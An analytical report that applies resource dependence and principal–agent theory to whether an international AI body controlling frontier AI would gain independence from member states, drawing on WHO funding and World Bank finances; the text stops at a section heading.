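# Would controlling frontier AI free an international body from its member states? Resource dependence and principal–agent accounts

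## The two theories and the question they are used to answer

States create international organizations, usually by treaty, to do work that no state does well alone, such as tracking epidemics, lending for roads and dams, and checking that nuclear fuel is not used in weapons. Few of these organizations own much. They depend on staff, expertise, money from their members, information from governments, land and legal protection in a host state (the state where an organization has offices or facilities), and governments' willingness to enforce the organization's decisions. Whoever supplies one of these things gains some leverage, meaning the ability to change an organization's conduct by supplying a resource, withholding it or attaching conditions to it.

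Governments are now discussing adding an international AI body to the list. Several states would set it up to develop, own, inspect or regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If the body controlled frontier AI, it could sell access and fund itself from the revenue. It could also use its own systems for analysis and technical work that would otherwise need experts on loan from member states. It would then depend less on money and experts that its members could withhold.

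But training and running frontier AI takes compute (chips, data centres and running time), a great deal of electricity, sites to build on, and engineers, who mostly work for a few companies. A body that no longer needed its members' money could come to depend on a chip maker or a host government instead. Substitution means replacing a resource so that its former supplier loses leverage. If the replacement gives someone else leverage, the result is shifted dependence. Would controlling frontier AI free an international body from its member states, or would it only shift the dependence?

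Sociologists developed resource dependence theory to explain how organizations cope when they need things that others control. Economists and political scientists developed principal–agent theory to explain what happens when one party hands a task to another. Hardly any published work applies either theory to a body that controls frontier AI. This report therefore takes its definitions from the original work on each theory and its evidence from older organizations, and its conclusions about an AI body are inferences from these.

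### What exists and what governments have proposed

An international AI body could set standards, inspect, or develop AI, and these jobs need very different resources. Setting standards takes experts, meeting rooms and governments willing to adopt the result. Inspection also takes access to laboratories, data centres and unreleased models, which an owner or a government can refuse. Development takes everything that a leading AI company buys. A claim about state leverage that holds for a standards office with forty staff may therefore fail for an industrial enterprise that develops AI and has its own power lines.

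The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is near the modest end of the range. Its founding members signed its agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. The 37 members include China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. A Council of member states makes decisions, and a secretariat of permanent staff carries them out. The priorities are training and joint research, matching suppliers of AI with users, and support for the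 United Nations. They do not include inspection or building frontier models. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether the organization will be genuinely plural or a channel for Chinese-led standards. China therefore hosts the organization and is also far better placed than most other members to supply what it is meant to share.

The United Nations itself has done more to discuss AI governance than to build institutions for it. Ten days before the Shanghai signing, a Global Dialogue on AI governance opened in Geneva. Roberto Viola, who delivered the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), described the dialogue as the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject.

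The proposal closest to a body with powers came on 21 September 2026. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published. It asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The request to UN members does not mention development. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which also belong to WAICO.

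The United States and China were absent from the call for frontier AI control that the Dutch government published. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also listed the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent the day after publication. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a global "technology stability" body, and that leaders behind the push regarded the United States as reluctant to address the technology's risks.

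Seven weeks later, some of the absentees signed a weaker agreement. On 9 November nine governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published with its list of signatories. They committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about incidents. The declaration creates no institution. National authorities still set or recognize the safety standards, and the signatories went no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Nine companies also signed, including the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the United States government did not. Some of an AI body's most likely suppliers might therefore be willing to cooperate while the state with legal authority over them stays outside.

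### Dependence as the other side of power

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, began by objecting that people call a person or group powerful without saying over whom, although the same person may dominate one neighbour and give way to another. He treated power as a property of a relation. On this view, it is useful to ask whether an AI body would have power over a particular actor, such as its host government or the company that sells it chips, but not whether it would be powerful in general.

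Emerson's definition of dependence has two parts. The dependence of A on B rises with A's "motivational investment" in goals that B controls, and falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation, counting what the alternatives would cost. Emerson wrote it D<sub>ab</sub>, and left the exact form of the function open as a matter for measurement. The power of A over B, P<sub>ab</sub>, is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. The central premise joins the two:

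P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>

A's power over B (P<sub>ab</sub>) equals B's dependence on A (D<sub>ba</sub>), and B's power over A (P<sub>ba</sub>) equals A's dependence on B (D<sub>ab</sub>). A's power advantage is the difference, P<sub>ab</sub> − P<sub>ba</sub>. Even when the difference is zero, each party may have great power over the other, as a state and an AI body would if the state supplied the body's only data centre and relied on it for the only trustworthy inspections of the state's rivals.

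Power in this sense is a potential, visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. This makes it hard to study in real organizations. If a donor and an agency go years without open conflict, the donor may have no leverage, or the agency may never have tested it. Emerson also described "cost reduction", a process that hides power because the weaker party comes to mind the demands less. If a secretariat's staff adopt a large donor's priorities as their own, for example, the donor's advantage is as large as before but nobody sees it used.

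Other changes alter the balance itself. If B is the weaker party, the definition allows exactly four:

1. B wants the goal less. An AI body short of chips gives up training large models and confines itself to testing other people's.
2. B finds other sources. The body buys from a second chip maker or rents from a second cloud company.
3. A comes to want more from B. The body gives the supplying state a prestigious seat, or early access to its models.
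4. A loses its alternatives. Emerson's case is the coalition, in which weaker parties unite and deal with A as a single actor, as workers do in a trade union. States that each want the same chips could buy only through the body, so that the supplier faces one customer where it had faced twenty.

The chip examples are inferences; Emerson's own examples were children looking for playmates and home builders looking for loans. Emerson also didn't predict in general which operation a weak party will use, which depends on the circumstances. The second operation looks difficult for frontier AI, since an alternative supplier must exist before anyone can cultivate it.

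Emerson's account of status helps explain which states could stay out of an AI body and what might bring them in. Suppose a group values its five members at 1 to 5, all five start out equally invested in it, and the most valued would also be welcome in other groups. The members' need for the group then runs in the opposite order, so the member the group needs most (5) needs the group least (1). The group is at a disadvantage of 4 against that member, who will be the first to leave. Emerson's remedy is the third operation, in which the group gives its most valued members status until they need the group as much as it needs them. If the members are states, the one with the most advanced AI companies is the most able to stay out of an AI body, and getting it to join would take a permanent seat or a weighted vote. The list of absentees from the September call fits this pattern, although the two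 largest absentees may have had quite different reasons.

### From persons to organizations

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik turned this into a theory of organizations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that three conditions determine how much an organization depends on an outside party: how important the resource is, how much discretion the party has over its allocation and use, and how few alternatives the organization has.

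A resource can be important in two ways. It can make up a large share of what an organization takes in, or the organization may be unable to function without it. Electricity is a small part of most office budgets, but few offices can function for a day without it. Discretion matters because a party can control a resource without owning it. A government that licenses chip exports may own no chips and still decide who gets them. The supplier with leverage over an AI body may therefore be the company that bills it or the state whose permission that company needs.

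Most of what followed concerns how organizations respond. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) condenses the theory into advice that managers should, roughly, choose the least constraining arrangement that still reduces uncertainty and dependence. It ranks the options by how much they restrict the organization. Keeping several suppliers restricts it least. Growing so large that others cannot let it fail also leaves it fairly free. Joining an association constrains it a little, and an alliance or joint venture constrains it more. Co-optation, which means giving the supplier's representative a seat on the governing board and so "trading sovereignty for support", goes further still. Merger constrains it most.

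International organizations can use many of the strategies on this list. An AI body could contract with several cloud companies, form a joint venture with a developer, or put a chip-producing state on its board. Absorbing a supplier is harder, because no organization can take over a state. But an AI body with large revenues could in principle buy a company or build a power station, which is one of the few real differences between it and earlier organizations.

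The evidence is uneven, as Davis and Cobb pointed out. Pfeffer and Salancik tested their account of mergers and shared directors on whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. Their 1978 book linked the number of directors that competitors share to how concentrated their industry is. But American law has forbidden competing firms to share directors since 1914, and actual competitors shared none. The statistical categories were so broad that drug makers and soap makers counted as one industry. Moreover, by the 1990s executives tended to think it a bad idea to give a supplier a board seat. The list is therefore more useful for describing what organizations can do than for predicting what they will do.

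Scholars of international relations have applied the theory mainly to cooperation among international organizations, where evidence for it is growing. They still disagree about its scope and how it fits with rival theories. Its account of power is so broad that almost any outcome can seem to confirm it afterwards, which is a good reason to decide what would count as leverage before looking at a case.

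### Delegation and its limits

The delegation account starts with why an organization has a task, a question resource dependence theory hardly addresses. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal, the party that hands over a task, to an agent, the party that carries it out. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it. The United States Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but that alone does not make it the president's principal. Congress becomes one when it authorizes the president to write environmental rules and keeps the power to withdraw that authority.

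In this scheme, states that face a common problem have three options. They can act alone. They can coordinate their policies and carry them out through national law, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Or they can agree on a policy and assign an organization to implement it. The Paris Declaration looks like the second option, and the institution proposed in the September call would be an example of the third.

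States might choose the third option because an organization can gather expertise that no single member has, settle disputes among members, and hold to a policy that each government would be tempted to drop when it became inconvenient. Hawkins and colleagues argue that delegation becomes more likely as these benefits grow, and less likely as members' preferences diverge or as voting rules depart from the real distribution of power. An AI body faces both obstacles. Governments disagree about whether frontier AI needs restraint at all, and a rule of one state, one vote would give Iceland and the United States equal weight despite their very unequal positions in the industry.

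Once the organization exists, it may do things that its principals did not want, which is called agency slack. Slack can be shirking, where the agent puts in too little effort, or slipping, where it moves policy towards its own preferences. An AI inspectorate that skipped difficult sites would be shirking, and one that used its access to press for a ban its members had rejected would be slipping. Slack is something an organization does, whereas autonomy is the range of decisions it can make and carry out without its members' consent. An agent can have plenty of autonomy and use all of it for its principals' benefit.

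Autonomy also differs from discretion, the leeway that a principal grants on purpose, so a broad mandate is poor evidence that an organization is autonomous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

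Principals narrow an agent's autonomy with several instruments. Screening comes first in time: members choose a director, and sometimes senior staff, whose views they already know. Monitoring follows, through reports, audits and complaints from outsiders whom the agent's conduct affects. Then there are budgets, which members can cut, delay or tie to a purpose; the World Health Organization's earmarked contributions, voluntary payments that a donor restricts to a chosen use, are a much-studied instance. Members can punish, for example by dismissing the head of the organization. They can also rewrite the mandate and take back some or all of the authority they gave. (International courts fit less well, since some scholars regard judges as trustees whom states appoint to use their own judgement.)

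Members pay for controls such as audits even when the agent is loyal, and Hawkins and colleagues count the expense of supervision as a loss from delegation, alongside the damage from slack. They still conclude that states can control an international agency about as well as a legislature can control a domestic one. That conclusion would be harder to sustain for an AI body because its work is harder to monitor. A member state can check a vaccination campaign by counting vaccinated children, but to check whether a laboratory has honestly reported its model's dangerous abilities, it needs people who understand the model. If the secretariat in turn delegates work to an AI system, that adds another step to the chain of delegation.

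An international organization usually answers to its members as a body. Political scientists call this body a collective principal, meaning that its members share one contract with the agent and must agree among themselves before they can change it. Multiple principals, by contrast, each have a separate contract with the agent and can end it alone. Sharing a contract protects the agent to a degree that depends on the voting rule.

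Suppose five states govern an AI laboratory and disagree about how much of its compute should go to safety testing. On a scale from 0 to 10, their preferred levels are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and each state likes a policy less the further it lies from its own preference. The secretariat sets the level at 8. If the members need unanimity to overrule it, the level stays at 8, because any reduction leaves the state at 9 worse off and any increase leaves the other four worse off. The secretariat can set any level from 2 to 9 for the same reason. If three votes suffice and any member may propose a change, the states at 2, 4 and 5 can bring the level down to 5, and no majority will then move it again. The staff, budget and technology are the same in both cases, so the voting rule accounts for nearly all of the secretariat's autonomy.

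### Where the two accounts part

Members have to win a vote to revoke a mandate, but a single member can stop paying without one. Principal–agent theory describes the first kind of control, and resource dependence theory describes the second. A state often has both, because it is part of a collective principal and also a separate supplier that can act alone. In the unanimity example, the state at 2 has no formal way to bring the level down from 8, but it may have an informal way if the laboratory's data centre is on its territory.

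The theories also differ on which parties are relevant. Some economists use "principal" for anyone who can affect an agent's incentives, which would make campaign donors the principals of legislators. Hawkins and colleagues reject that usage because it would turn almost every strategic relation into delegation. Under their narrower definition, a chip maker is a third party because it never granted the AI body any authority and has none to revoke. They expect third parties to lobby the principals or influence the agent directly, but third parties are not part of the contract that their theory is about. Resource dependence theory does not make this distinction, so a company that had no part in founding the body counts as much as a founding state if the body needs what it sells.

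This is the more important difference for an AI body. Delegation theory is good at showing whether and when member states lose control, but less good at showing who gains it. Resource dependence theory shows who holds the leverage next, but not whether a given use of it is legitimate. In Emerson's terms, a member that cuts funding after the organization breaks its mandate is doing the same thing as a cloud company that threatens to cut service to win a favourable rule. Most people would want to distinguish the two, and the notion of a mandate makes that possible.

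Both accounts are open to the objection that they tend to measure an organization's independence by how far its staff can defy its members. An organization with a tiny and obedient staff can still act against a member's wishes if it has a rule by which some members bind the rest. If a council decides by majority that every member must open its data centres to inspection, the two states that voted against have lost control of the outcome, even though the staff have only followed the council's instructions.

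Emerson's theory allows for this by treating a group as a "collective actor", so that a member who resists a rule faces all the others at once. For a group of N members, Emerson counted N relations, one between the group and each member, rather than the N(N−1)/2 relations between pairs of members. "Free from its member states" can therefore mean free from each of them individually or free from all of them together, and the first is far easier to achieve. WAICO's Council could in principle become independent of any one member while its secretariat still did only clerical work. That independence may not last, because a majority can outvote the state that supplies the electricity but cannot make that state keep supplying it.

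### Sixty per cent from one state, or twelve from each of five

Two imaginary AI bodies illustrate the effect of concentrated funding. Each has a budget of $100 million a year and a reserve of $30 million, and needs at least $70 million a year to keep its core staff and facilities. The first gets $60 million from one state, while the second gets $12 million from each of five states. Both collect the remaining $40 million from many small contributors.

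| If one large contributor stops paying | One state gives 60% | Five states give 12% each |
|---|---|---|
| Income left | $40 million | $88 million |
| Increase the other contributors need to fill the gap | 150% | about 14% |
| Time until the reserve runs out, with spending unchanged | 6 months | 2½ years |
| Large contributors that must leave before income falls below core costs | 1 | 3 |

The five states together supply exactly what the single state supplies. The second body is safer because three governments are unlikely to withdraw over the same grievance, but how much safer depends on how much the five disagree. If they are close allies that settle their position in advance, they form a coalition in Emerson's sense, and the second body is as dependent as the one with a single 60% contributor.

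The first body may also have some power over its large contributor, because the contributor may need it. Suppose that the body's dependence on the state scores 5, and the state's dependence on the body scores only 1 because the state has its own good AI laboratories and inspectors. The state's power advantage is then 4. If the body is the only inspectorate that a rival power will admit to its data centres, the state's dependence might score 4, which would reduce its advantage to 1. The state could still wreck the body by leaving, but both sides would know that it would lose something it could not replace.

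The kind of payment also matters, because a government has less lawful discretion over sixty million dollars in assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed formula, than over the same sum in voluntary gifts. It still has some discretion, since it can fall behind on what it owes and bargain over the arrears.

A budget share also measures only the size of a contribution. If the second body, with its five balanced contributors, ran its models in a single data centre and spent 5% of its budget on electricity, the government that controls the grid connection could stop the work in an afternoon, even if it paid nothing into the budget. The state that gives 60% to the first body would have to wait half a year for that body's reserve to run out.

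### Four questions to put to any supplier

Together, the two theories give a test for any organization and any resource. The test is to ask what is supplied, who supplies it, how quickly its withdrawal would hurt the organization, and what could replace it.

"What" has to be more specific than "technology", because an AI body might own its trained models outright and still rent the machines that run them. "Who" means the party with discretion over the supply, which may not be the immediate supplier. A company may need approval from a licensing office, and a member state's contribution may depend on a legislature that votes the money every year. If the supplier is also a member, its vote and its supply have to be considered separately, because it can lose one and keep the other.

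The last two questions need to be considered together. H is the time until withdrawal does serious damage, and R is the time needed to find a replacement. If R is shorter than H, the organization can replace the supplier before serious damage occurs, so it need not give way. If R is longer, the organization must give way or suffer for a period of R − H. The first imaginary body has a reserve that lasts six months. If its members agree new contributions only once a year, it could be unable to pay for its work for up to six months. Electricity for a large data centre is far harder to store than money, so H is hours or days, while R is years because a new site with a grid connection takes that long to build.

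Chips differ from both because those already installed keep working after a supplier stops selling. A body cut off from new chips would go on running its existing models much as before, and would lose ground only as others trained on better hardware. An inspectorate that tests other people's models might be able to tolerate that loss for some years. For a body whose influence came from having the most capable system in the world, H would equal the length of its lead.

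## The World Health Organization: control through funding

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Each member state has one vote in the World Health Assembly, which adopts the programme and budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the secretariat. Malawi and Germany therefore have equal votes, but Germany has more say in what the WHO does.

The assembly's votes decide less than that, because it has no power over how donors restrict most of the money. Members owe assessed contributions, or dues. Governments, foundations and other bodies add voluntary contributions, most of which they earmark for a disease, a region or a single project. Heldt (2017), in *Regaining control of errant agents?*, put the voluntary share of the WHO's budget at 40% in 1980, more than half in 1990 and over 70% by 2011. In 2018, 83% of the WHO's $2.9 billion revenue came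 from sources other than dues, according to data that Jankauskas (2021) compiled in *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations*.

A few donors supply much of the voluntary money, and some of them are not states. Heldt reports that the United States gave about $300 million in dues and voluntary contributions in 2014. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, which owes no dues and has no vote, gave $256 million that year. In the 2022–23 budget period, the three largest contributors were, in order, the United States, Germany and the Gates Foundation.

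### From the assembly's vote to the donor's contract

Control moves from the assembly to the donors in several steps, none of which looks like a change to the constitution. The assembly adopts a programme with a budget, but Goetz and Patz point out in *Resourcing International Organizations* that this budget is a target for revenue and spending, not money in hand. Dues cover a small part of the target, so the secretariat has to find donors for the rest. Each donor chooses which programmes to fund and signs a separate agreement that sets the purposes and reporting terms. Staff may not move that money to other programmes, and a programme that attracts no donor is not carried out. By the next budget round, the secretariat knows which proposals will attract donors and has a reason to write more of them.

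Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, point out that the assembly is a collective principal, while the earmarking donors are multiple principals. A foundation can therefore become a principal of the WHO without being a member, at least for the projects it pays for.

If a health body has $100 million, of which $20 million is dues and $80 million is earmarked, its donors decide how 80% of its budget is used.

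| $ million | Assembly's plan | Donors' earmarks | Dues | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Primary care | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Polio | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The donors' $20 million for surveillance gives them no real control, because the assembly wanted to spend more than that on surveillance anyway and can spend its dues on other programs. Donors do gain control through their polio money, because they gave $60 million when the assembly wanted to spend only $20 million, and the dues are too small to offset the difference. As a result, polio receives $40 million that the assembly would have spent on other programs.

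If the polio donors would have given the same $40 million without the right to earmark it, the assembly lost control of that money. If they would have given nothing, the extra polio work is a bonus and the other programmes are no worse off. *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) offers some support for the second possibility. Earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of development organizations' funding in 2020, while unrestricted core funding stayed largely stable.

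According to Graham (2024), in *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, the UN's early voluntary programmes for technical assistance prohibited earmarks. The UN relaxed those rules from the 1960s because countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden had offered money for specific purposes, and nobody involved meant to take decisions away from the governing bodies. Decades later, donors used the relaxed rules to replace unrestricted money with earmarked money instead of adding to it. By 2021 donors had earmarked 61% of the UN system's $60 billion, and nearly 80% of contributions to its development work. Both accounts may be right, since a flat core budget can itself result from donors earmarking every new dollar.

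*Money and multilateralism* (Graham, 2015) had earlier made the theoretical case that a funding rule is a form of government. Members decide collectively how to spend mandatory dues, while donors decide how their restricted gifts are spent. On this view, the value of a poor state's equal vote depends on how much of the budget the members control.

### What donors get, and what it costs

Earmarking also affects how an organization employs its staff. Ege and Bauer (2017), in *How Financial Resources Affect the Autonomy of International Public Administrations*, followed the finances and personnel of 15 UN agencies over time. More voluntary money led to more staff, but the larger its share of an agency's total funding, the more the agency cut the proportion of staff on permanent contracts in the following years. Ege and Bauer measured contracts, not decisions, but it is an easy inference that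 an official whose job ends with a grant has more reason to please the donor than one with a permanent contract.

Heinzel and colleagues tested whether earmarking, which gives donors more control, also improves results, as it might if donors who watch closely catch waste. They studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organizations approved between 1990 and 2020, comparing earmarked with core-funded projects inside each organization and allowing for country, sector and year. The earmarked projects did worse, and at the World Bank, where supervision costs were available for 3,086 projects, they were also less cost-effective. Heinzel and colleagues favour the explanation that staff spend time raising funds and reporting to donors that they would otherwise spend on the project. Another possible explanation is that donors earmark money for pet projects that would have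 gone badly under any rules, and a second, instrumental-variable analysis was meant to deal with that.

The WHO was not among the five, and its vaccination campaigns are quite different from power-station loans. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya studied a wider range of organizations, using 64 performance assessments of 32 organizations from 2009 to 2021. When the earmarked share of funding rose by one standard deviation, the quality of planning, management and monitoring fell by over a third of a standard deviation. They found no effect on whether the organizations achieved relevant and lasting results. One of their examples is the WHO, which in 2016 wrote 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports to individual donors, or about twelve reports per working day.

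The two studies' findings about results are mostly compatible. Heinzel and colleagues used ratings of how well each organization had designed and supervised a project, and deliberately excluded ratings of whether the project had met its objectives. So both teams found worse administration, but neither showed that the people a project was meant to help ended up worse off. Donors may accept some lost efficiency in exchange for choosing where the money goes.

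### When members get control back

Choosing the WHO's projects is different from controlling the organization, as its history in the 1980s and 1990s shows. Heldt compared that history with a dispute at the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, to ask when states can rein in an agent that has acted against their wishes.

In May and June 2015 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, opened talks with Greece on bridge financing from an EU fund, although euro-area governments opposed using it. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, with Dutch and Finnish support, objected that the Commission had gone beyond its mandate. Schäuble proposed moving some of its powers to a separate administration. The governments already met in standing committees to which Commission officials reported at every stage of a loan programme, so they knew what was going on and could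 threaten a reply within weeks. Heldt counts this as control regained. (In July the EU's member governments approved a bridge loan of about €7 billion from that same fund, so what they had recovered was the decision, and not a different outcome.)

The WHO's members had a harder time controlling it. In the 1980s the secretariat promoted programmes that developing countries wanted but the United States and others disliked. Members cut the regular budget, moved money into funds for specific programmes and brought in outside inspectors. The Reagan administration gave the World Bank more for health than the WHO's whole annual budget. Permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998. Yet the secretariat agreed to carry out only a third of the inspectors' recommendations from 2001. The states in each of the WHO's six regions elect the director of their regional office, so neither the Director-General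 nor the wider membership could easily dismiss these directors. When the African office refused to hand over information, the external auditor resigned.

Heldt draws three conditions from the comparison: central monitoring, an organization with few independent parts, and a credible threat of punishment. Because the two cases differ on all three, comparing them can't show which condition mattered. Heldt's argument about money is the most useful part here. Staff numbers rose again after 1999, to 6,233 by about 2015, because members were no longer the only source of funds. A budget cut disciplines an agency only if nobody else will replace the money. Earmarking, meanwhile, gave each donor firm control over its own projects but left the members as a group with little control over the secretariat.

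Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *More control–less agency slack?*, examined eight organizations and found that how tightly members controlled an organization did not reliably predict whether its staff followed their wishes. Jankauskas's dissertation, which contains a version of this research, reports scores on two indices. The control index, from 0 to 6, combined such things as who appoints senior staff, how often the board meets and how much revenue is voluntary. The second index, also up to 6, drew on 131 interviews to measure how far staff pushed their own initiatives.

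The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scored 4.9 for control and 5.5 for staff initiative. NATO, the military alliance, scored 2.1 and 1.5. The WHO was in the lower middle on both, at about 2.4 and 3. Across all eight organizations, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.07, which is close to zero. One IMF official told the interviewers that staff sometimes delivered major papers late, leaving the board little choice but to follow management.

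Eight organizations are too few to rule out that control works. Members may watch the IMF closely because its staff are pushy, which would hide any restraining effect of their oversight. Staff who push hard may also be serving their mandate well. The scores still count against the simple assumption that staff will slack whenever they can and that more oversight always stops them.

### The American exit as a test

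In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the exit took effect a year later. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, describes the effects, drawing on Reuters and the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. The United States withdrew its dues and voluntary contributions, and several other countries then reduced theirs. The WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. About a quarter of its staff, 2,371 of the 9,401 employed at the start of 2025, left through layoffs and resignations. The WHO's budget is a target, so the $1.1 billion difference is a cut in planned spending, and it can't all be attributed to the United States.

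The damage was great, but it would amount to leverage only if it had led the WHO to do something the United States wanted. The American deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, accused the WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan at the end of 2019 about the outbreak in Wuhan, and the reorganization did not address that complaint. WHO policy even moved against American wishes. Trump's order had told American officials to stop negotiating a pandemic agreement, and the assembly adopted the agreement without them in May 2025.

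Perhaps the money never gave the United States much power over policy, or perhaps the United States did not really use that power. A threat changes conduct only if complying will avert it, and an order to leave gives the other side no reason to comply. It is also unclear whether the exit was punishment for agency slack. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, studied 16 UN institutions and treated cuts to staff and budget as signs that slack had occurred, with Trump's earlier threat to leave the WHO as an example. They acknowledge that a member may also punish an agency that kept to its mandate, because the member's own preferences have changed. That explanation fits the exit at least as well, since a new president had brought in a new policy.

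Nobody filled the gap, though in May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Even if China pays it all, $100 million a year would cover less than a fifth of the shortfall of about $550 million a year. By October 2026 林 could find no record of any payment, and 自由時報's *一毛未付？美退出WHO 北京喊捐159億兌現多少竟成謎* (2026), from another Taiwanese outlet, also reported that it was unclear how much had arrived. China is now the largest payer of assessed contributions, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025. Assessed contributions do not let a state choose programmes. China has instead sought influence through the assembly's votes by nominating a health official, Song Li, for Director-General, which costs far less than replacing American money.

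The members responded by raising dues by 20%, which the assembly approved in May 2025. The United States had owed 22% of the total, so the increase roughly makes up for the lost American dues (1.2 × 0.78 ≈ 0.94) but does not replace the lost gifts. It also leaves the assembly in control of a larger share of a smaller budget. *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026), from Russia's state news agency РИА Новости, reports that in September 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the WHO was in crisis and said that no new wave of cuts was coming. A Director-General would probably say so in any case. But if this is true, the WHO has already absorbed most of the loss of its largest donor, and a second American threat would give the United States less influence over it.

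The United States gave up its vote on the next Director-General, its place in negotiations over health rules, and the chance to attach conditions to next year's funding. It can still fund health work through other organizations, as it did in the 1980s, and Tedros's successor may value the prospect of its return. In Emerson's terms, though, American power came from the WHO's dependence on the United States, and by leaving, the United States forced the WHO to reduce that dependence.

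### An AI body with donors

The claims about AI that follow are inferences from the WHO. An international AI body that relied on voluntary money would probably see the same drift, and the consequences would be worse for inspection than for health. A state or company that pays for tests of frontier models may well have an interest in leaving its own models untested, whereas a polio donor has no interest in leaving other diseases untreated. The council could vote to examine every developer and then find money for cyberattack tests on foreign models but none for visits to the donors' own laboratories, even if no one vetoed anything.

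Companies could acquire this position more easily than the Gates Foundation did, because they can give in kind. If a cloud provider donates computing time for one type of evaluation, that gift is earmarked just as money would be. Hiring specialists on two-year contracts tied to a grant would add to the problem, because many would expect to work next for one of the companies they were inspecting.

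The obvious safeguard is to fund inspections from dues alone and let donors earmark money for training or research, where their preferences do less harm. The hypothetical health budget suggests that dues must cover every task donors would rather leave undone. Founders could also cap any one contributor's share and require notice before a member stops paying. Daugirdas (2021) argues that international organizations need formal rules for voluntary contributions, which have mostly lacked them. Graham's history is a reason to write such rules at the start. In 2018 UN members signed a compact to shift money back towards core funding, but the core share of voluntary funding has since fallen.

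However, dues would not protect the body against an exit like the American one. The WHO lost a quarter of its staff but can still fight epidemics in its remaining member states. If the state with the leading AI companies left an inspectorate, the other members could replace all its funding but would still have no right to enter those companies' laboratories.

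## The World Bank: what its own income did to member control

The WHO has to persuade funders to pay for most of its work in every budget round. The World Bank, which lends to governments for roads, schools and power lines, has covered its running costs from its own earnings for decades. If members controlled international organizations mainly through money, the Bank should be among the freest.

The Bank is two lenders that share one staff. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) began work in 1946 and lends at close to market rates, mostly to middle-income countries. The International Development Association (IDA), created in 1960, gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. IBRD earns money, while IDA gives much of its money away and has to ask for more every three years.

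### How $24 billion supports $288 billion of loans

A state that joins IBRD buys shares but pays for only a small part of them. The part it pays is called paid-in capital. The rest, callable capital, is a promise to pay if IBRD cannot meet its debts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026), members have committed $332 billion, of which $24 billion is paid in and $308 billion is callable. IBRD tells investors that it may use callable capital only to honour its bonds and guarantees, not to make loans. It has never called any of it.

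IBRD raises most of the money it lends by selling bonds. Suppose members pay $100 into a bank that must keep its equity (what it owns minus what it owes) at or above 18% of its loans, IBRD's current minimum.

1. The bank can lend 100 ÷ 0.18 = $556, so it sells $456 of bonds.
2. It pays bondholders 4% and charges borrowers 4.9%. Interest brings in $27.20 and costs $18.20, which leaves $9.
3. Staff, offices and provisions for bad loans take $4 of that.
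4. The bank keeps the other $5. Its equity is now $105, and it can lend up to $583.

The interest rates are invented, but the gap between them is about what IBRD earned in the nine months to March 2026. Of the $9, $4 comes from lending out the members' $100, on which the bank pays no interest. IBRD's *Management’s Discussion & Analysis and Condensed Quarterly Financial Statements* (2026) shows a similar split. In those nine months, loans funded by equity produced $1.6 billion of the $3.5 billion that IBRD earned on lending after borrowing costs.

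The fourth step matters most over time, and IBRD has had income to allocate every year since 1964. By June 2025 it had $40.4 billion in retained earnings, compared with $22.9 billion paid in by members. A year later it had $288 billion of loans outstanding, according to the World Bank's *Financial Results*, or twelve dollars for every dollar of paid-in capital. The United States, the largest shareholder, has paid in only $4.1 billion since the 1940s.

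### What members can no longer withhold

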